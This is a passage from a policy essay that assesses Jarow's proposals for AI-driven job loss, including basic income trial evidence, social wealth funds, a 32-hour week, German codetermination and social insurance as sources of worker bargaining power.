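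The other outcomes are harder to reconcile with Jarow's 2020 hopes. He expected free time to produce new ideas and useful unpaid work, and gave Darwin as an example. Vivalt and colleagues found that time spent on leisure increased most, and could rule out even small increases in time spent on child care or self-improvement. Recipients became more interested in starting a business but were no more likely to start one. Younger recipients may have pursued more education, though the evidence is weak. Recipients felt better in the first year, but the gain then faded.

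*The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) found that parents who received the larger payment spent more on their children and reported supervising them more closely.

The results on job quality matter most for Jarow's argument about the power to refuse bad work. Recipients' spells without a job lasted 0.8 months longer than the comparison group's average of 7.8 months, so some people probably used the money to wait. Yet recipients' jobs were no better, and the researchers could rule out a wage gain of more than 60 cents. A universal payment might do more, because employers would face a whole workforce able to refuse them instead of 1,000 scattered people, but the trial could not test this.

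Smaller trials have produced more favourable but less reliable results. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) reviewed 122 American pilots for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. In the 30 randomised trials with employment results, the share of people in work rose by 0.8 percentage points on average. Half of these trials paid 151 people or fewer, and on average they lost track of 37 percent of participants. In the four trials that paid at least 500 people, employment fell by 3.2 percentage points on average. In these four, employment fell by about 1.8 percent for every 10 percent rise in income.

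Corinth and Mayhew also cite evidence that complicates Jarow's claim in Vox that employment "hardly budged" when the United States temporarily expanded its child tax credit in 2021. Other studies of the credit had mixed results, but one used tax records to compare parents of children just under six, who qualified for $3,600 a child, with parents of slightly older children, who qualified for $3,000. It found a larger response to extra income than the four big trials did. Jarow did add that a permanent payment might affect work more than a temporary one.

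Outside donors or governments funded all these trials and participants paid no new tax for them, so they show only how people respond to extra income. A national UBI would need higher taxes, and an NIT would shrink as earnings rose, so both would reduce the reward for an extra hour of work. The fall in work could therefore be larger than in the trials. It would matter less if AI had already made jobs scarce, since people who stopped working might make room for others who wanted a job.

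### Who owns the assets

A basic income redistributes money after companies and landlords have collected it, without changing what they own. Jarow himself raised this objection before the 2020 essay. In *The Commodification Problem, Universal Basic Assets, & Social Innovations*, an issue of Mind Matters from about 2019, he conceded that UBI alone "might do more harm than good". He compared concentrated assets to planets, whose mass pulls in whatever a government redistributes.

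He took the alternative, "universal basic assets", from the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, who wants to distribute ownership and control as well as income. The most detailed plan Jarow found was by Matt Bruenig of the People's Policy Project, a left-wing think tank. Under Bruenig's plan, the government would gradually buy stocks, bonds and property for a social wealth fund and give every American one share. Nobody could sell their share, but each share would pay a yearly dividend.

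By May 2020, Jarow had concluded that such a fund could not yet replace a basic income. A $10 trillion fund that paid out 4 percent a year would give each person only $1,000 to $2,000. At the same rate, covering the $3.2 trillion cost of a poverty-line payment to every adult would take an $80 trillion fund. He therefore proposed a guaranteed floor funded by steady taxes, with a social dividend on top that could rise and fall with the fund's returns. He also supported codetermination, because a basic income strengthens workers when they choose a job but does little for them once they have taken it.

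In the example of the three people, shared ownership and a smaller tax could produce the same incomes as the 40 percent tax on wages and profit. If all three owned the machine equally, each would receive $10,000 of its $30,000 profit, and a 10 percent tax on the top earner's wages would give each another $2,000. Under public ownership, the displaced worker would not depend on the government's ability to tax the machine's profit every year. But someone would have to buy the machine first, which would be much cheaper before it became so profitable.

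Critics have renewed the objection as AI companies have taken up basic income. In 2025, The New Republic complained that the industry loves the idea "for all the wrong reasons". It cited Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. One of the company's founders promised that a basic income would let displaced workers keep a high standard of living. In 2019, Jarow had quoted a similar complaint from Mazzucato, who called UBI a "handout" that Silicon Valley likes to support. He answered in 2020 that cash and changes in ownership serve different purposes and that governments should pursue both.

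Some newer proposals do combine them. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, told Semafor that he wants an "AI Dividend" funded by a tax on AI use and by government stakes in leading AI companies. Payments would start automatically once economic data showed serious disruption. Bores wants the government to acquire the stakes before a few companies have captured the gains. Bourne, however, thinks it is too early to create a costly benefit for a jobs crisis that has not happened.

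Epoch AI, a research organisation, distinguishes a government-owned fund from "universal basic capital", under which people own the assets themselves, perhaps including shares in AI companies. If people could sell their shares, they might spend the money and later have neither a wage nor a dividend. Bruenig's ban on sales, which Jarow reported with approval, would prevent this, but it would also stop people from using their share to buy a house or start a business.

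## Shorter hours, bargaining power and social insurance

In March 2024, Jarow wrote about working hours again in a Vox article on Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a 32-hour week. He supports shorter hours, but expects workers to win them through bargaining first and law second. His case therefore depends on where workers get their bargaining power and whether they would keep it as AI improves.

### How the bill would cut hours

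Federal law in the United States sets no maximum working week for adults, but employers must pay most hourly workers one and a half times their normal rate for each hour beyond 40. The bill would lower this threshold to 32 hours over four years and bar employers from cutting weekly pay to compensate. *Here's how Bernie Sanders wants to give you a 32-hour workweek* (Bynum, 2024) describes the aim as an extra day off for hourly workers.

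Suppose someone earns $25 an hour for 40 hours, or $1,000 a week. If hours fall by 20 percent to 32 and weekly pay stays the same, hourly pay rises by 25 percent to $31.25. Jarow calls this a 20 percent raise, which slightly understates the increase for employers. An employer who still wants 40 hours must pay time and a half, or $46.88 an hour, for the last eight, which brings the week's wages to $1,375.

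The ban on pay cuts matters as much as the threshold, because 32 hours at the old hourly rate would pay only $800. The ban would be harder to enforce for new hires, who have no earlier wage to compare. The bill would also leave out many of the people whose jobs AI leaders expect to automate first, because overtime law exempts many salaried professionals. A firm could have a software engineer work 50 hours a week without paying overtime.

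Sanders argues that workers have already earned shorter hours. His fact sheet, *Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act*, puts the rise in their productivity since the 1940s at more than 400 percent. The sociologist Juliet Schor gave a similar figure at the bill's hearing, recorded in the Senate HELP Committee's *Workers Should Benefit from New Technology and Increased Productivity* (2024). But the data in her written testimony show output per hour rising from $22 in 1950 to $83 in 2022, an increase of about 280 percent. That gain is large, but today's wages and profits already include it, so a new cut in hours would have to be paid for from profits or future growth.

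### Bargains before laws

Jarow's main historical example is codetermination in Germany, where workers gained seats on company boards in several steps:

- **1918:** Unions and employers signed the Stinnes-Legien Agreement days after the end of the First World War. Employers recognised the unions and accepted works councils, which are elected bodies that represent employees within a workplace.
- **1922:** A law gave workers two seats on company supervisory boards, which appoint and oversee the executives.
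- **1951:** A law gave workers in large coal and steel companies half the seats.
- **1976:** A law extended this to other companies with more than 2,000 employees, but gave shareholders the casting vote.

Jarow takes his explanation from the legal scholar Ewan McGaughey. Some economists had claimed that codetermination would hardly exist unless the law required it. In *The codetermination bargains* (2015), McGaughey replies that unions and employers agreed to it first and that legislators then copied their agreements. He names two conditions that made this possible, which Jarow describes as near-equal bargaining power and a labour movement united on one aim.

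McGaughey's first condition is only that the inequality of power was "temporarily less pronounced". This makes Jarow's programme look more achievable, since workers would not need to match their employers' strength. But the inequality narrowed because Germany had lost a war. In 1918 workers' councils had seized several cities, and employers feared a revolution. *Codetermination and power in the workplace* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2022) notes that the same agreement introduced the eight-hour day, so Jarow's example bears directly on working hours.

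The second round of bargains fits his sequence less well. McGaughey (2017), in *Good for Governance*, calls it a myth that the British occupiers imposed codetermination after 1945. Yet German History in Documents and Images' *The Hattenheim Talks (January 1950)* records that the British introduced equal board seats in the Ruhr in 1947, with union support and despite opposition from the coal and steel industry. Jäger and colleagues credit both the unions and the British, which seems the fairest reading. McGaughey's second condition fits the evidence better, since German History in Documents and Images reports that by 1947 union leaders had begun to turn from seeking nationalisation to demanding equal seats.

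Unions then tried to extend equal seats to the whole economy. By 1952 employers had recovered, and workers outside coal and steel got only a third of the seats.

The American eight-hour day also followed decades of pressure. Unions made it a central demand in 1886, and Congress granted it to railway workers in 1916, when their unions were threatening a national strike. In 1933 the Senate voted 53 to 30 for a 30-hour week, but business opposition defeated the bill. The National Labor Relations Act protected the right to organise in 1935, and union membership grew quickly before the 40-hour standard took effect in 1940. So law helped to create the bargaining power that Jarow wants to come first. Only about one in ten American employees now belongs to a union, and most of the others have no union bargaining for them.

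Recent bargaining over hours has had mixed results. The United Auto Workers called for a 32-hour week during its 2023 strike and won large raises, but not the shorter week. In Germany, the metalworkers' union IG Metall held 24-hour strikes in 2018 and won each worker the right to cut the week from 35 hours to as few as 28. Pencavel (2018) notes in *The Future of Hours of Work?* that workers who do so are paid only for the hours they work. The agreement therefore gives workers the option of less work that Jarow favours, but not at full pay.

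Codetermination has had less effect than Jarow hopes. Jäger and colleagues find that minority board seats for workers have no effect on wages and at most slightly improve job security. Shareholders can always outvote the workers' representatives, who often defer to them on strategy. Works councils have more influence over hours. In Germany they have binding rights over working time, and during recessions they have sometimes negotiated shorter hours or lower pay to prevent layoffs. But strong councils may protect existing staff at the expense of job seekers. If AI mainly reduces the hiring of young workers, a council could save every current job without helping them find work.

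### How social insurance supports bargaining

Workers who can get by for a few months without wages can hold out longer for better terms. Jarow therefore treats social insurance as a source of bargaining power as well as protection against hardship. He recommends better unemployment insurance, portable benefits, a child tax credit and the Ghent system.

American unemployment insurance typically replaces about half of a worker's lost wages, up to a cap, and in most states lasts no more than 26 weeks. Larger payments that lasted longer would make losing a job less frightening. An expanded child tax credit would do something similar for parents if it also reached those with no earnings, as the 2021 version did.

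Portable benefits, such as health cover and pensions, stay with a worker who changes jobs. They would make it easier to leave a bad employer and could make shorter hours cheaper to offer. Four people working 40 hours and five people working 32 hours both supply 160 hours a week. If the employer pays $8,000 a year for each person's health insurance, the fifth person adds $8,000 to its costs. If it instead pays into a portable fund for each hour worked, its benefit costs are the same in both cases.

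Under the Ghent system, named after the Belgian city where it began, unions run unemployment insurance funds with state support, which gives workers who want insurance a reason to join a union. Sweden, Denmark and Finland have versions of it, and about two-thirds of Swedish and Danish employees are union members. It is the only one of Jarow's four measures that would directly help unions recruit. But the effect depends on unions being the obvious place to buy insurance. In Finland, a fund founded in 1992 offered cover without union membership, and many workers chose it instead.

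Job loss caused by AI would strain American unemployment insurance. Six months of benefits may be enough for someone waiting for a similar job, but not for someone whose occupation is disappearing. The system also leaves out people who have never had a job. Because employers' tax rates depend on their layoffs, a company can shrink without paying a higher rate by not replacing people who leave. Employers also pay these taxes on their payrolls, so revenue could shrink just as claims rose.

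Wage insurance, which Tawil wants governments to test, would address part of this. If a displaced worker moved from a $60,000 job to a $40,000 one, a scheme that covered half the loss would pay $10,000 a year. It would not help someone who found no job. Unemployment insurance could also have an automatic trigger, like the one Bores proposed for his AI Dividend, that extends benefits before Congress agrees on a new law.

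### Higher prices, automation and lost jobs

Senator Bill Cassidy, the senior Republican on the committee, told the hearing that a mandatory 32-hour week would destroy some employers and lead others to send jobs abroad, automate them or sharply raise prices. He did not object to companies choosing shorter hours voluntarily.

To illustrate his warning about automation, suppose a machine can do an hour of someone's work for $28. An employer who pays $25 an hour will keep the worker, but one who has to pay $31.25 will buy the machine. If the shorter week raises workers' output per hour by 25 percent, the labour cost per unit of output stays the same and the employer has no new reason to automate. The objection is therefore strongest where output per hour is hard to raise. Cassidy's example was a family restaurant, which needs someone on every shift however well rested the staff are.

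Jarow's answer is to rely mainly on bargaining. Unions and employers can agree on different hours for a restaurant and a software company, whereas a national threshold applies to both. This addresses the complaint about a uniform rule, but employers still have an incentive to automate, since a raise costs them just as much when a union wins it. Automation can also help shorten hours. When Kickstarter, the crowdfunding company, moved to a four-day week, it invested in more automation for its customer support team, and its staff went on to work nine fewer hours a week on average.

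The best evidence on productivity and well-being comes from companies that, like Kickstarter, volunteered to try a four-day week. *Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek Finds Improvements in Workers’ Well-Being* (Fan, Schor and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The organisations first reorganised their work, for example by cutting meetings, and then tried a four-day week at full pay for six months. The researchers surveyed employees before and after.

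Average burnout fell from 2.83 to 2.38 on a five-point scale, but barely changed among 285 employees at organisations that kept their usual hours. The Jerusalem Post reported that job satisfaction rose from 7.07 to 7.59 out of 10. Fan told Scientific American, in *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier*, that the team had wondered whether people would rush to finish their work and feel worse, but stress fell. Dolan (2025), in *Large-scale trial finds four-day workweek improves employee well-being and physical health*, attributes much of the benefit to better sleep and a stronger sense of being able to do the job.

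The four-day week trials did not assign organisations at random, and employees rated their own well-being knowing that a good result might preserve their day off. The researchers think they probably overestimated the effect, according to *What Did the Four-Day Week Trials Actually Measure?*, a review by the software company Soon. The *Peer Review File* shows that *Nature Human Behaviour* rejected an earlier version of the paper and reconsidered after the researchers appealed.

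Cassidy's objection depends more on output than on burnout, and the evidence on output is weaker. Schor told the Senate HELP Committee that 91 percent of the companies in a larger sample of 202 had kept the four-day week after at least a year, which suggests the shorter week did them no serious harm. But she had no common measure of productivity, and most of the companies were white-collar firms. The statistician Liberty Vittert, whom Cassidy had invited, objected that firms with time to waste are the most likely to volunteer, and that manual workers have few meetings to cut. These are good reasons not to apply the results to every employer.

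Vittert's counterexample, Japan, is much weaker. Between 1988 and 1996 Japan was moving to a legal week of 40 hours, and its economy grew. She and Cassidy both said, wrongly, that it cut its week from 46 hours to 30 over that period and lost 20 percent of its output.

A smaller cut might bring much of the benefit. Jarosch and colleagues (2025) found that more than two-thirds of full-time workers in German survey data worked longer than they wanted to. They estimated that the best limit for Germany was 37 hours a week, and that white-collar and high-income workers were among those who would gain most. A shorter week might therefore do less for the low-paid people at the centre of Jarow's argument about time inequality. But the estimate reflects current productivity, and a large gain from AI could justify a lower limit.

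### Sharing the work that remains

The economist Alex Tabarrok has applied the same idea to a much larger loss of work. He says that 40 percent unemployment and a three-day week amount to the same reduction in work, and that a society could also take the reduction as longer retirement (Lichtenberg 2026, *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*).

The arithmetic is simple for 100 people who each work 40 hours at $25 an hour:

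| | People in work | Hours each | Total hours | Weekly pay | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 40 | 4,000 | $1,000 each | $100,000 |
| 40% unemployment | 60 | 40 | 2,400 | $1,000 each for those in work | $60,000 |
| Three-day week, same hourly pay | 100 | 24 | 2,400 | $600 each | $60,000 |
| Three-day week, same weekly pay | 100 | 24 | 2,400 | $1,000 each | $100,000 |

A three-day week spreads the loss of work evenly, but by itself it doesn't replace the lost pay. To keep everyone on $1,000 a week, employers would have to raise hourly pay by two-thirds, to $41.67. They could afford this if machines did the missing work for very little, because the shorter week would save them $40,000 a week in wages if hourly pay stayed the same. Whether workers received that money would depend on their bargaining power or on taxes.

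Sanders applies this reasoning to individual companies. In June 2025, he said that an employer whose staff became more productive with AI should cut their week to 32 hours instead of laying them off (The Washington Times, 2025). In the example, a 32-hour week would spread the remaining 2,400 hours over 75 people, so unemployment would be 25 percent instead of 40. The week would have to be even shorter to employ the other 25, or they would need another source of income.

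Work is also harder to share than the table implies. If AI replaced most paralegals but few nurses, the paralegals could not take over the nurses' spare shifts without years of training. Sharing works best within one occupation or firm, where a works council or union can arrange it. About half of American states support this through unemployment insurance, which pays part of the lost wages when an employer cuts everyone's hours instead of laying some people off. These benefits suit a temporary slump, but they run out within a year, so they would not support a permanent three-day week.

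In 1955, Walter Reuther, then head of the United Auto Workers, told the Senate that a 30- or 35-hour week could be a "shock absorber" while automation spread. The standard week stayed at 40 hours, and employers still needed workers because new jobs replaced those lost to machines.

### Whether workers could still bargain

The "abundance" movement wants governments to make it easier to build housing, energy and infrastructure. In his April 2025 essay *Abundance is up for grabs*, Jarow called on the movement to add free time and worker power to its agenda.

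The abundance movement's best-known book, *Abundance* (2025) by Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, opens with a vision of 2050 in which AI lets most people finish a week's work in a few days without losing pay. In the passage, quoted by 48 Hills, everyone shares in AI's profits because AI draws on humanity's collective knowledge. Jarow made a similar argument for basic income in 2020. This argument is a reason to share the profits, but companies would still have to be forced to share them, which is why worker power matters. Lindsey (2025), in *Back to the future*, also thinks an abundance movement could free people from much paid work, and looks to new social movements for support.

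Workers' power comes largely from the damage they can do by stopping work. *Leveraging AI against Capitalism*, an essay that calls for a 15-hour week, argues that workers lose this power once employers no longer need their labour. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, raises the same problem.

Suppose a worker produces $2,000 of output a week and will not accept less than $600. The worker and employer can bargain over any wage between those figures. If a machine can do the same work for $900, the employer will pay no more than $900. If the machine costs $500, no wage suits both sides, and a strike only makes the employer buy the machine sooner.

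This shows a limit in Jarow's case for social insurance. Better unemployment benefits or a basic income would let the worker hold out for more than $600, but would not raise the most the employer is willing to pay. So they strengthen workers' bargaining position only while the employer still gains by hiring them.

Electricians and nurses may remain hard to replace after AI can do most office work, so they could still strike for better terms when office workers no longer can. To help other workers, they would have to use their bargaining power for a common aim, such as shorter hours for everyone or a public share of AI profits. This is McGaughey's second condition, and it would become harder to meet as the interests of secure and displaced workers diverged.

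Workers could also try to secure legal rights while employers still need them. The evidence from Germany on whether such rights last is mixed. During the 1920s, courts and employers weakened the works councils that labour had won after the war, and the Nazis then abolished them. The laws passed since 1951 have survived for decades, with support from voters and many managers. But these rights depend on the number of employees. Workers can elect a third of the board in companies with more than 500 staff and half in those with more than 2,000, so a highly automated company with 400 employees could be among the richest in the country without having to give its workers any board seats.

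People without bargaining power could still use their votes to demand taxes on AI profits or public ownership. The law would then have to come first, the reverse of the order Jarow expects.
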